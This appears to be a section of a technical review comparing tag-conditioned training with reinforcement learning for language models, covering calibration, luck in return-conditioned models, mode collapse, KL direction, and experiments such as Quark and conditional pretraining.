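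The source of the tagged answers and the number of rounds can matter as much as the choice between tagging and reinforcement learning. Tagging the residents' answers preserves calibration, but tagging the model's own answers over many rounds makes the model as certain as reinforcement learning with a weak penalty would.

### The problem of luck

In the village example, a lucky guess gets the same tag as an informed answer. A related problem arises when chance affects the result after the model has acted, as in a card game or an investment. A model conditioned on a good result then learns from records in which luck was unusually good.

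*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows this with a gambling example for decision transformers and similar models, which act by conditioning on a high reward. The training data comes from choosing at random among three actions. The first is safe and always gives a reward of 1. The second is a gamble that appears, from the averages the paper reports, to give either 1 or −6 with equal chance, for an average of −2.5. The third is also a gamble, but it never gives exactly 1.

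Suppose a user asks the model for a reward of 1. All of the safe choices in the data earned that, and so did half of the choices of the first gamble. The records with a reward of 1 therefore contain two safe choices for every gamble, and the model gambles a third of the time. Its average reward is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5)\approx-0.17.$$

The user asks for 1 but gets a small loss on average, even though one action guarantees 1. More data doesn't help because the model has already learned the selected records perfectly.

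The model is again calibrated to its text, since a third of the records with a reward of 1 contain the gamble. But the gamble always wins in those records, so if the model also predicted the result, it would put the chance of winning at 100% when the true chance is 50%. Paster and colleagues point out that no way of acting in the real environment could produce such a set of records.

Asking for a higher reward can lead a model to choose a worse action, as *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) shows with another example. To put numbers on it, suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.9, the other gives 1 with a probability of 10% and otherwise 0, and the data contains both equally often. If a user asks for 1, the model always picks the second action, because only that action ever gave 1,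 and it gets 0.1 on average. If the user had asked for 0.9, the model would have picked the first action.

Sometimes no request will make the model reliably choose the best action. Suppose the good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 90% and the bad one with probability 10%, but the people who produced the data chose the good action only 10% of the time. The successful records are then evenly split between the two actions, since $0.1\times0.9=0.9\times0.1$. A model conditioned on success picks each action half the time and averages a reward of 0.5, instead of the 0.9 it would get by always choosing the good action. Repeated conditioning ruined the forecast about villages, but it improves the decision here. A second round, on the model's own successes, would raise the share of good actions to 90%, and a third would raise it to about 99%.

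Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the result can fall short of the request:

$$\text{requested reward}-\text{average reward}\le\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest chance that an action doesn't have its usual effect, $\alpha$ is the smallest share of the data from any starting point that earned the requested reward, and $H$ is the number of steps. The theorem also requires the requested reward to decrease by the amount the model has already earned. If nothing after the start is random, $\epsilon=0$ and the model achieves the requested reward. With one step, $\epsilon=0.01$ and a request that a tenth of the data satisfied, the shortfall is at most 0.12. If only a hundredth of the data satisfied the request, the limit rises to 1.02, which guarantees nothing when rewards run from 0 to 1. A very strict "good" tag can therefore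 be risky when results depend partly on luck, because many of the best results may have been lucky.

Much preference data for language models doesn't have this problem. The automatic scorers of Korbak, Shi and colleagues computed each tag from the text alone, so the same sentence always got the same score. Luck affects a tag when it depends on something outside the text, such as which rater read a joke, or whether a website was working when a model tried to book a flight.

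### Fixing the labels

Paster and colleagues propose fixing this by labeling each record with the average result of behaving that way, instead of the result that happened to follow. In the gamble, every record of the losing bet, including the wins, gets the label −2.5, and every safe choice gets 1. A request for 1 then produces only safe choices.

In longer tasks, it is harder to know which records show the same behaviour, so the ESPER method trains a network to sort them into groups. A second network is trained to predict what the environment will do next with the help of the group label. The first network learns to make the label useless for that prediction, so that the groups don't separate lucky records from unlucky ones. The label must also help predict the actions, because otherwise the first network could put every record into a single group. ESPER then averages the rewards within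 each group and trains an ordinary conditioned model on the averages.

In the gambling task, ESPER scored the maximum of 1, while ordinary conditioning scored −0.02 at best. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where making a 128 tile gives a reward of 1, ESPER scored 0.81 and ordinary conditioning scored 0.57. Increasing the ordinary model's training data from 5% to 100% of five million game frames didn't help. These results come from three training runs per method on small games. ESPER also needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and Paster and colleagues warn that its training can be sensitive to the settings.

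Other reinforcement learning methods account for luck by estimating the average value of each action. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare conditioning with dynamic programming, which builds these estimates from individual transitions and so doesn't need near-certain outcomes. RLHF also averages over luck if the reward comes from real results, because training includes a gamble's losses as well as its wins. But if the model writes the result itself, as in a story about a gambler, both conditioning and RLHF can make wins too likely. In RLHF, for example, raters who prefer happy endings would reward the model for writing that the gambler won.

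Averaging the labels corrects the model's decisions, but the probabilities it assigns to answers still aren't forecasts. In the village example, every "yes" would get the label 0.8 and every "no" would get 0.2. A user who asked for 0.8 would then get "yes" every time. This is the best choice for someone who must answer "yes" or "no", but the model's 100% probability of "yes" is no longer an estimate of the share of villages that have a station.

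### The case for saying "probably"

Perhaps a helpful model's token probabilities shouldn't be forecasts. Paul Christiano, who had worked on tuning language models at OpenAI, argued this in a comment on the forum post *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The post described how text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, often gave nearly all its probability to one answer. Its author first attributed this to RLHF but later corrected the claim, because OpenAI had not trained that model with RLHF.

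Christiano argued that a model that assigns a claim 80% probability should answer "probably" every time someone asks whether it is true, rather than "yes" to 80% of the people who ask and "no" to the rest. On this view, the model should express its confidence in the wording of its answer, and a token probability near 100% only means that the model would almost always choose that wording.

A suitable reward could teach a model to state calibrated confidence. Suppose the model has to state its confidence $c$ that a village has a station, and loses $(1-c)^2$ if there is one and $c^2$ if there isn't. If 80% of such villages have a station, its average loss is $0.8(1-c)^2+0.2c^2$, which is lowest at $c=0.8$. The best policy is therefore to write "80%" every time. The stated confidence is then calibrated, even though the model assigns 100% probability to the token that expresses it.

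The argument also applies to conditional training. If raters prefer "probably" to a bare "yes", the good-tagged text will use "probably" often, and so will a perfectly trained tag-conditioned model. Such a model can be calibrated to that text and still be nearly certain of its next word.

If the argument is right, we can no longer read token probabilities as degrees of belief in a claim. The argument also weakens any test that forces a tuned model to choose between "yes" and "no" or among four lettered options. A model that always picks the likelier option will look overconfident on such a test, even if it would have said "probably" in a free answer.

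Christiano expected text-davinci-002 to fall short of the ideal. He thought it wasn't competent enough to say "probably" every time and would just say "yes", so the user would lose the uncertainty. He wrote that reading the confidence from the probabilities is a plausible way around this, but only for the model without such tuning.

The argument also doesn't show that a model uses words like "probably" accurately. If it uses "probably" for a thousand claims, someone still has to check whether the share that are true matches what the word is supposed to convey, say around 80%.

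The argument also doesn't justify a loss of variety on questions that have no factual answer. Answering "probably Luna" doesn't help someone who wants a name for a cat, and Christiano agreed that variety is useful when users pick their favourite from several answers. A standard reward model can't reward variety directly because it scores each answer separately.

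## Why real training misses its target

The formulas for the two targets describe where training would end if it ran forever. Real training takes a limited number of steps, each using a small sample of text. Ordinary conditional training draws these samples from a fixed collection, but in RLHF the model generates them, so the more often it already gives an answer, the more often that answer appears in training.

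### How one good answer crowds out another

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this feedback is enough to cause mode collapse. They analyse a stripped-down model that chooses among a few complete answers. Each answer $i$ has an adjustable score $z_i$, and its probability $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{z_i}$. Training moves the scores in whatever direction increases the average reward fastest, so each score changes at the rate

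$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r),$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward of the model's current answers. The difference $r_i-\bar r$ is the answer's advantage. The factor $p_i$ appears because the model gets feedback on an answer only when it gives that answer. Two answers with equal rewards have equal advantages, but the more common one gets the bigger update.

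Suppose A and B are both correct and earn 1, while C is wrong and earns 0. The model starts at 40% for A, 20% for B and 40% for C. The average reward is 0.6, so A's score rises at a rate of $0.4\times0.4=0.16$ and B's at $0.2\times0.4=0.08$. Solving the equation for later stages of training gives these figures:

| C (wrong) | A (correct) | B (correct) | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 2 |
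| 8% | 72% | 20% | 3.5 |
| 2% | 84% | 14% | 6 |
| 0.5% | 91% | 8% | 11 |

The RLHF target would have kept the odds at 2 to 1. Instead, training makes B rarer than it was before, even though B is correct.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that the odds grow exponentially. The example suggests slower growth when correct answers have equal rewards. A correct answer's advantage equals the share of wrong answers, so it shrinks as the model improves, and the odds eventually grow only with about the square root of training time. If every answer had the same reward from the start, all the advantages would be zero and the probabilities would not change. A small lead also grows slowly. If A started at 31% and B at 29%, the odds of A over B would reach only about 1.4 to 1 by the time wrong answers had fallen to 0.4%.

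The equation also leaves out the KL penalty, which lowers an answer's net reward as the answer becomes more common and so pushes the odds back towards the reference model's. This push can be very weak when $\beta$ is small. If A's odds against B have grown to ten times the reference model's, the penalty raises B's net reward relative to A's by $\beta\ln 10$, which is 0.23 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.0023 at $\beta=0.001$.

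*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) concludes instead that group relative policy optimization (GRPO) preserves the odds between two correct answers on average. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. In the paper's equations, the odds between two answers depend on the difference in their advantages, without the extra factor $p_i$. The two analyses make different assumptions about how an update changes the probabilities. A real network shares its parameters across all its answers and probably matches neither set of assumptions exactly, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone whether large models drift steadily towards their most common correct answer.

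Even without a steady drift, chance can remove an answer. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a finite batch can contain unequal numbers of equally likely answers. If a model draws eight samples from two such answers, it gets an even split only 27% of the time. Training then reinforces whichever answer came up more, which makes that answer more likely in the next batch.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this to genetic drift, in which a gene variant with no advantage spreads or dies out by luck. In a population of constant size, one variant eventually takes over, and each variant's chance of being the one that does equals its original share. If the analogy holds, each model would keep only one of the correct answers, and across a large set of separately trained models, the share that keeps each answer would match the base model's odds among the correct answers.

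### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by the answer's current probability. This cancels the factor $p_i$, so each answer's probability becomes proportional to its reward, and A and B would both end at 50%.

In practice, the algorithm estimates the probabilities from each group of samples. If a group of eight contains six copies of A and two of B, each A gets a reward of $1/0.75\approx1.33$ and each B gets $1/0.25=4$, so the total reward for each answer is 8. A lower limit on the estimated probability keeps very rare answers from getting very large rewards.

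One experiment used a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A model trained with GRPO reached both early in training but ended up at the 35-path destination nearly every time, even with an entropy bonus. With the correction, the model kept reaching both.

The main test on language models used Gemma-3 4B and puzzles with a known, complete list of valid answers. Sinha and colleagues measured the share of valid answers that the trained model's samples covered, averaged over five runs:

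| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, but they are differences between trained models. Without a figure for the model before training, we can't tell how much variety GRPO had removed and how much the correction added. The first gain also depends on the settings. The 43.9% was the best of 15 combinations of group size and probability limit, and groups of four reached only 17.6%.

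The correction doesn't apply directly to PPO with a learned value estimate, which most early RLHF used. It also requires a way to decide when two answers are the same, which is easy for a graph but hard for an essay. Like the reward changes GX-Chen and colleagues propose, it discards the base model's odds.

In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models on problems with checkable answers and found that accuracy improved for a while, then dropped abruptly. This happened with three reinforcement learning algorithms, and also when they added a KL or similar penalty to GRPO. They attribute the drop to the loss of all but one solution strategy. A strategy here is a group of solutions that the same training updates make more or less likely together. Their proof that one strategy takes over covers only a limited stretch of training, and they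 expect some runs to escape this outcome. None of the runs used human ratings, so they are indirect evidence about RLHF.

### The two directions of KL divergence

Likelihood training minimizes forward KL to its target, while RLHF minimizes reverse KL. To see the effect of this difference, suppose raters like short and long answers to a prompt but dislike medium ones, so the target has two peaks, with 49.5% of answers short, 1% medium and 49.5% long. Suppose also that the model is so limited that it can only spread its answers evenly over the three lengths, or make 98% of them short, 1% medium and 1% long.

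| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Mostly short | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL averages over the target's answers. Nearly half of those are long, so a model that almost never writes long answers has a high loss. Reverse KL averages over the model's own answers. The mostly short model rarely writes a long answer, so leaving them out adds little to its loss, whereas the evenly spread model puts a third of its answers in the valley, which raises its loss. Forward KL therefore favours a model that covers both peaks, while reverse KL favours one that concentrates on a single peak.

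This rule has exceptions. In *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025) fitted a single bell curve to a two-peaked distribution by minimizing reverse KL, and the fitted curve covered both peaks. Reverse KL includes a term that favours high entropy, which in their example outweighed the penalty for placing probability between the peaks, where the target has little. They also varied the weight of this term when tuning a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO. Raising it from 1 to 1.2 increased the model's entropy from 1.32 to 1.72, and lowering it to 0.8 reduced the entropy to 0.98.

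A language model can represent any distribution over the next token, so it doesn't have the bell curve's limitation at any one position. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) accordingly notes that the two directions lead to the same solution for language models when training estimates them properly.

But the direction of the KL still affects how long the model takes to reach the target. Suppose answer B should have a probability of 30% and currently has 0.1%, with the rest on A. In the stripped-down model, forward KL pushes B's score up at a rate of $0.3-0.001=0.299$. Under reverse KL, the push again includes B's own probability as a factor, so it is only about 0.006, roughly 50 times weaker. Both lead to 30% eventually, but if training stops early, the model trained with reverse KL will still hardly ever answer B. Sampling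 makes this worse, because a group of eight answers would include B less than 1% of the time.

Developers can't simply switch reinforcement learning to forward KL because, as *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains, estimating it directly requires samples from the target, which nobody can draw efficiently. Kruszewski and colleagues get around this by reweighting the model's own samples. They test a family of divergences ranging from forward to reverse KL on proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. Models trained with settings near reverse KL were most likely to succeed on a single attempt, while those trained with settings near forward KL were most likely to succeed at least once in 256 attempts.

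Training code can also differ from the formula it is meant to implement. According to *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the usual GRPO objective gives a biased estimate of the KL penalty's effect and in practice minimizes forward KL from the base model. An experiment labelled "reverse KL" may therefore have tested something else.

### How conditional training fails

Likelihood training heavily penalises a model for leaving out any part of the tagged data. If the model gives a good-tagged answer a probability of one in a million, that example adds 13.8 to the loss, compared with 0.7 at a probability of 50%. This encourages the model to cover the full range of answers, but only those in the data.

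Li and colleagues explain what goes wrong when there are few training examples. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the training example contains the third. One step of ordinary cross-entropy training, which maximizes next-token likelihood, changes their scores in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. The step lowers the score of every alternative, including good ones. Training on "I like coffee", for example, makes "tea" less likely.

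Repeated training on a single example pushes "coffee" towards 100%, because there are no other examples containing "tea" to push its score back up, as there would be in a large collection. A tagged set with one good answer per prompt can therefore produce something like mode collapse without any reinforcement learning. Duplicates cause a related problem, because a thousand copies of one answer make it look a thousand times as common.

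The alternative that Li and colleagues propose, GEM, takes probability mainly from the model's most likely wrong tokens and so protects the less likely alternatives. In its simplest version, it stops once the correct token is the most likely one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 61,000 examples, three times over. The average entropy of its next-token predictions was 0.42 with cross-entropy and 0.76 with GEM. They also compared 32 answers to each of 100 questions, using three measures on which a higher number means more variety:

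| Measure | Base model | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences within an answer | 23.3 | 22.5 | 25.8 |
| Difference in wording between answers | 73.6 | 71.1 | 75.4 |
| Difference in meaning between answers | 14.2 | 13.9 | 15.4 |

Cross-entropy training reduced variety on all three measures, but only slightly. The base model needed five worked examples in its prompt, which probably made its answers more alike and the reduction look smaller. The training answers came from other language models, including GPT-4, so some of the lost variety may have been missing from the data too. The extra variety from GEM was useful. With 100 attempts at each programming problem, the GEM-trained model solved 82.5% at least once, compared with 75.5% for cross-entropy, while its success rate on single attempts stayed about the same.

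GEM also makes the model somewhat less calibrated to the text. At its theoretical solution, each probability is proportional to the data's probability raised to the power $\beta$, where $\beta$ is a GEM setting unrelated to the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.7$, the value used in the experiments, odds of 4 to 1 in the data become about 2.6 to 1 in the model, even with unlimited data. A developer who wants a predictor would do better to collect more examples than to use GEM.

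Quality tags, which none of those examples had, bring further problems. One is that the tags may be wrong. In the earlier cat-name example, 20% of the base model's answers were obscene. If 5% of the tags are wrong at random, about 1.3% of the answers tagged good are obscene, and a model that learned the data perfectly would produce obscene answers at that rate when given the good tag. Random errors don't change the relative odds of the acceptable names, but a scorer that systematically and wrongly marks down one dialect would make that dialect rarer in the model's output.

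The model may also ignore the tag. Knowing a good-or-bad tag can reduce the average loss on a text by at most 1 bit, because the tag carries no more information than that. For a text of 500 tokens with one tag at the start, this is at most 0.002 bits per token, so training puts little pressure on the model to use the tag. A model that ignores the tag keeps its full variety and remains calibrated to the whole collection, including the bad text. A high diversity score can therefore mean that the method did nothing, so developers should check that the good and bad tags produce different outputs.

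With numerical tags, a user can request a reward that no training text received. If the tags go up to 8 and the user asks for 10, the training loss doesn't constrain the output, because no example had that tag. The model might write as if the tag were 8, or it might produce nonsense. Its probabilities can't be calibrated to text with that reward, because the training data contains none. The guarantee from Brandfonbrener and colleagues doesn't help, since its bound becomes infinite when no training data has the requested reward.

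### Which problems are specific to reinforcement learning

Ignored tags and out-of-range requests affect only tagged models. Small datasets affect both methods, because RLHF normally starts with supervised fine-tuning and its reward model also learns from a limited set of comparisons. Rating errors also affect both methods, but a small $\beta$ in RLHF can turn a slight error into a large change in the odds.

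Whether training crowds out equally good answers depends on where the training samples come from, which doesn't correspond exactly to the choice between tagging and reinforcement learning. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* also analyses STaR, which uses ordinary next-token training on a model's own correct solutions. In the paper's equations, the most common correct solution steadily takes over under STaR, whereas under GRPO only chance shifts the odds between correct solutions. By the same analysis, DPO evens out the probabilities of preferred answers, although it optimizes the RLHF objective. A developer who repeatedly tags a model's own outputs and trains on them could therefore create much the same feedback loop as in RLHF.

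Training on the model's own samples also has a benefit. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models learned to navigate streets using compass directions, then had to use left and right. Reinforcement learning raised per-step accuracy on the new version from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. He also reports that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that reinforcement learning retained earlier skills better because it used the model's own samples, and that negative feedback on bad answers made no noticeable difference. Each update starts from something the model already does, so the model tends to stay closer to where it began. A model trained with reinforcement learning can therefore keep more of its general abilities and still give nearly the same answer every time someone repeats a question.

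## Experiments that compared tagging with reinforcement learning

Few experiments have trained models with each method and measured how varied their output is. The two most direct date from 2022 and 2023, and both used versions of GPT-2, a family of OpenAI models that is tiny by current standards. One compared PPO with a method that combines tags and reinforcement learning. The other put tags into the pretraining text and also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but the paper omits the results of the latter.

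### Quark and PPO

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) trained GPT-2 large to write less toxic text. The method, also called Quark, works in rounds. The model writes continuations of 85,000 prompts, and Google's toxicity scorer, Perspective, rates each one from 0 (toxic) to 1 (harmless). The continuations go into a growing pool, which the algorithm sorts by score and divides into five equal groups, each with its own tag. The model then trains on all five groups by next-token likelihood, with each group's tag in the prompt. In later rounds and in the final tests, it writes with the tag of the least toxic group in its prompt.

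Quark also has a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.05. Unlike the RLHF penalty, it uses the original model, GPT-2, as the first argument of the KL divergence, so it is highest when the trained model gives low probability to words that GPT-2 would likely have used.

For comparison, Lu and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-2 large with PPO and the usual KL penalty. They tested every model on 10,000 harmless prompts, with 25 continuations per prompt.

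| Measure | GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest toxicity among 25 continuations, on average | 0.527 | 0.218 | 0.196 |
| Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | 52.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Perplexity | 11.31 | 14.27 | 12.47 |
| Distinct two-word sequences | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Distinct three-word sequences | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A perplexity of 12 means that a larger version of GPT-2 was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely ones. Low perplexity can mean that a text is fluent, but also that it is predictable, so perplexity doesn't measure variety. The last two rows show the number of different word sequences divided by the length of the text.

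Quark and PPO lost the same small amount of variety by this count. On story-writing prompts, which neither model had trained on, Quark scored 0.82 and 0.85, the same as GPT-2, and PPO's scores were 0.01 lower. Lu and colleagues couldn't do enough repeated runs to give error bars, so a gap this small means little. They also describe searching for good settings for Quark but not for PPO.

Quark's advantage on toxicity is uncertain too. Human raters compared pairs of continuations for 100 of the original prompts and judged each method's text less toxic 12% of the time. They judged Quark's text more fluent 28% of the time and PPO's 18% of the time. On the story prompts, they judged Quark's text less toxic 15% of the time and PPO's 8% of the time.

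A second task was to continue a prompt with the opposite sentiment, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. GPT-2 never continued the negative test prompts positively. After training for positive sentiment, the PPO model did so 43.1% of the time and the Quark model 46.6%. Training for negative sentiment reduced the share of positive continuations after positive prompts from 99.1% to 32.2% with PPO and 27.5% with Quark. The scores for distinct two-word sequences were again almost equal, at 0.80 for both methods after training for positive sentiment, and 0.81 for PPO and 0.80 for Quark after training for negative sentiment.

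The sentiment results also include CTRL, which Keskar and colleagues trained on a fixed collection of text with control codes. Unlike Quark, it never learned from its own outputs, so it is a purer case of conditional training. Its diversity scores were 0.83 for two-word sequences and 0.86 for three-word ones, slightly above PPO's 0.80 and 0.84. But it continued only 18.9% of the negative prompts positively, less than half of PPO's figure. CTRL is also a larger model with different training text, so we can't attribute its extra diversity to the tags.

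### What the word counts could miss

Lu and colleagues define their diversity score as the number of distinct word sequences divided by the length of the text. This definition doesn't specify whether to count each continuation separately or all 25 continuations of a prompt together. If a model writes the same 20-word sentence 25 times, and the sentence contains 19 distinct word pairs, counting each copy separately gives a score of $19/20=0.95$, while counting all the copies together gives $19/500\approx0.04$.

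Even the pooled count would miss a loss of variety in meaning, such as a drift towards the same subject whatever the prompt.

The printed examples hint at such a drift. The sentiment classifier was trained on film reviews, and Lu and colleagues show three continuations by the PPO model trained for positive sentiment. In one, a sentence about Americans and Western Europeans is followed by "My first gripe with this film", and another comments on an actor's performance. None of Quark's three continuations mentions films. Three examples are too few to establish a drift, but they illustrate a kind of narrowing that word counts can't detect.

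A collapse could even improve the toxicity results. Suppose each continuation has a 3% chance of being toxic. If the 25 continuations are independent, the chance that at least one is toxic is $1-0.97^{25}\approx53\%$. If they are all identical, it is 3%. A model could thus lower this chance from 53% to 3% by repeating itself, without becoming less toxic on average. Collapse cannot fully explain the experiment's results, however, because human raters, who saw individual continuations, judged Quark less toxic than GPT-2 by 21% to 7%.

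### What kept Quark's outputs varied

Lu and colleagues varied one part of the method at a time and tested each resulting model on separate validation prompts. Removing the KL penalty had no visible effect on variety, with scores staying at 0.79 for distinct two-word sequences and 0.83 for three-word ones, but perplexity rose from 12.72 to 13.29. Increasing the penalty's weight made the text more fluent and slightly more toxic. Dividing the pool into more groups made the language slightly worse but reduced toxicity, because the top group then contained only the very best texts.

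Training on only the best group made a much larger difference:

| Training data | Highest toxicity, on average | Perplexity | Distinct two-word sequences | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five groups | 0.194 | 12.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Best group only | 0.115 | 21.92 | 0.43 | 0.66 |

This model was trained with next-token likelihood on tagged text but lost far more variety than the PPO model. Tags and likelihood training are therefore not enough to preserve variety when a model repeatedly learns from its own best outputs. The result fits the analysis of STaR in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, in which the most common correct solution displaces the others.

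Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the texts in the best group. With a fifth of the texts and the same number of updates, each text would come up about five times as often. Variety rose when the model added new samples to the pool more often, which fits this explanation.

If every training text has the top tag, the tag carries no information, so another run that trained on the best group without tags should have given about the same result. But in that run, distinct three-word sequences stayed at 0.77 instead of falling to 0.66, and the average highest toxicity was 0.263 instead of 0.115. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and without repeated runs it's hard to know how much of it is chance.

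Another experiment by Lu and colleagues gives some evidence about calibration to the text. They took a smaller GPT-2 model that had already trained on Wikipedia articles and used Quark to stop it repeating itself, rewarding it for a higher share of distinct word sequences. They then measured how well it predicted real Wikipedia text. Its perplexity rose from 24.23 to 26.22, an increase in loss of about 0.11 bits per token, but its most likely next token was right more often, 41.6% of the time instead of 39.6%.

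A model that guesses better but gives the actual text less probability may have become overconfident. The change was small, though, and the model still predicted Wikipedia well. The starting model's figures also come from another team's paper, so differences in how the teams ran the test could explain part of the change. The experiment had no PPO model, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would have done more damage.

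### Why Quark is a hybrid

A tag-conditioned model in the strict sense learns from a fixed collection of text. Quark's training text comes from the model itself and changes every round. The top tag's meaning changes too, because it marks the best fifth of the current pool rather than a fixed level of quality. Toxicity fell in all five groups as training went on. There is therefore no fixed body of text to check the model's probabilities against.

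The update rule is also close to reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, a policy gradient method, the family to which PPO belongs, moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right],$$

where $A(y)$ is the advantage of text $y$. Likelihood training on a text moves the parameters along $\nabla\log\pi(y)$. As *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* points out, likelihood training on a model's own samples is therefore a policy gradient in which every sample has an advantage of 1.

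Quark trains the model's behaviour under each tag only on samples that carry that tag. If the pool contained only fresh samples, all generated with the top tag, the best fifth would keep that tag and the rest would get lower ones. At the start of the round, the update to the model's behaviour under the top tag would then be the same as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for the best fifth and 0 for the rest. The real pool also contains older samples, so the two updates match less closely.

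Lu and colleagues call Quark an online, off-policy reinforcement learning algorithm. "Off-policy" means that it also learns from samples generated by earlier versions of the model. Quark and PPO both train a model on its own outputs, so the tie between them is weak evidence about a model trained only to predict a fixed collection of text.

### Tags throughout pretraining

The pretraining experiments of Korbak and colleagues are a cleaner test of conditional training because the tagged text was fixed. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, with separate models for toxicity, personal information and Python style.

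For each task, the experiments compared ordinary pretraining with conditional training and four other methods. Filtering discards badly scored documents. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of each token in a badly scored segment. The other two are offline reinforcement learning methods, which learn from rewards attached to existing text rather than from the model's own samples.

Conditional training worked well at its main purpose, reducing toxicity. The average toxicity of 4,096 samples was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training.

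Korbak and colleagues measured the variety of samples from the toxicity and personal-information models. Conditional training lowered the entropy of the words in the samples relative to ordinary pretraining, though the share of distinct words within a sample changed less. Models trained with the two offline reinforcement learning methods roughly matched ordinary pretraining in entropy but repeated words slightly more within a sample. No method caused entropy to collapse or led to severe repetition.

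This only appears to contradict the idea that tags preserve variety and reinforcement learning destroys it, because the offline methods barely changed the model's training. The simpler of the two, reward-weighted regression, multiplies each segment's contribution to the likelihood by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the segment's reward. With unlimited data, the probability of a segment $x$ after a given text becomes proportional to $p(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$, which has the same form as the RLHF target.

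For toxicity, the reward was minus the probability that a sentence is toxic, and the chosen $\beta$ was 1. A sentence that was certainly toxic kept $e^{-1}\approx37\%$ of the weight of a harmless one. For personal information, the reward was minus the number of items per character, and $\beta$ was 10. A 100-character sentence with one email address had a reward of −0.01 and kept 99.9% of its weight. Training with such weights is almost the same as ordinary pretraining, so it's no surprise that the entropy hardly changed. Both offline methods also reduced the unwanted content only slightly.

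The offline methods' larger batches could also account for some of their extra repetition. In the toxicity runs, their batches were 16 times as large as those of the other methods, so they made about a sixteenth as many updates on the same amount of text and may have learned less. After further training on a standard set of language-understanding tasks, the two offline models averaged 58.2 and 66.0, compared with 72.1 for ordinary pretraining and 71.4 for conditional training.

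The fall in entropy under conditional training could reflect a narrower range of text, since samples without insults use fewer kinds of words. Filtering, which uses the same scorer without tags, also lowered entropy to some degree, so at least part of the fall probably comes from removing badly scored text. Estimating the expected fall would require the entropy of the good-tagged training text, but Korbak and colleagues compare the models only with ordinary pretraining.

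### KL divergence from GPT-3

Korbak and colleagues also tested how well each model could still predict ordinary text. They took 4,096 samples from GPT-3, each up to 64 tokens long and drawn at a temperature of 1, and calculated

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{GPT-3}}\,\|\,\pi)\approx\frac{1}{4096}\sum_{n=1}^{4096}\log\frac{p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x_n)}{\pi(x_n)}.$$

For the code models, the experiments used a version of Codex, a model trained on code, instead of GPT-3. All models for a task were scored on the same samples, so their scores differ only because of the probability $\pi(x_n)$ each model assigns to those samples. A model that had collapsed onto a few kinds of text would assign very little probability to most of the samples and get a high score. A low score therefore indicates that a model can still predict a wide range of text.

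Conditional training did best on this test among the methods that used rewards. On toxicity, it produced the least toxic samples and had the lowest divergence from GPT-3. On the other two tasks, no method beat it on both measures. The offline reinforcement learning methods had clearly higher divergence than ordinary pretraining.

The score reflects intended changes as well as damage, because GPT-3 sometimes writes text that the tagged model is supposed to avoid. If 1% of the samples are toxic, and training makes them a thousand times less likely without changing the relative odds of the rest, the divergence rises by about 0.06, even though this is exactly the change the developers wanted. The unusual format, with a single good tag before each GPT-3 sample, may also have made the tagged model's score somewhat worse.

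More importantly, the test measures distance from a general-purpose predictor, not calibration to the good-tagged text. The result makes good calibration more plausible, since a model that predicts general text well has probably not become wildly overconfident. Calibration would still need to be checked directly against good-tagged text.

Results on two ordinary benchmarks give mixed support. On the first, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the tag-conditioned models were slightly more accurate than the models with ordinary pretraining. The second tests writing Python functions and counts a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts works, so varied attempts help. Conditional training did worse on it than ordinary pretraining, which only filtering matched. The tagged code model may have lost useful variety, or it may just have been worse at programming.

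### The missing comparison with RLHF

The experiments so far lack a model trained by RLHF from the same starting point. Korbak and colleagues report in a footnote that they tried reinforcement learning with KL penalties to tune models after ordinary pretraining, but excluded it because the results weren't competitive with supervised fine-tuning. They give no figures for the resulting models' toxicity, entropy or divergence from GPT-3.

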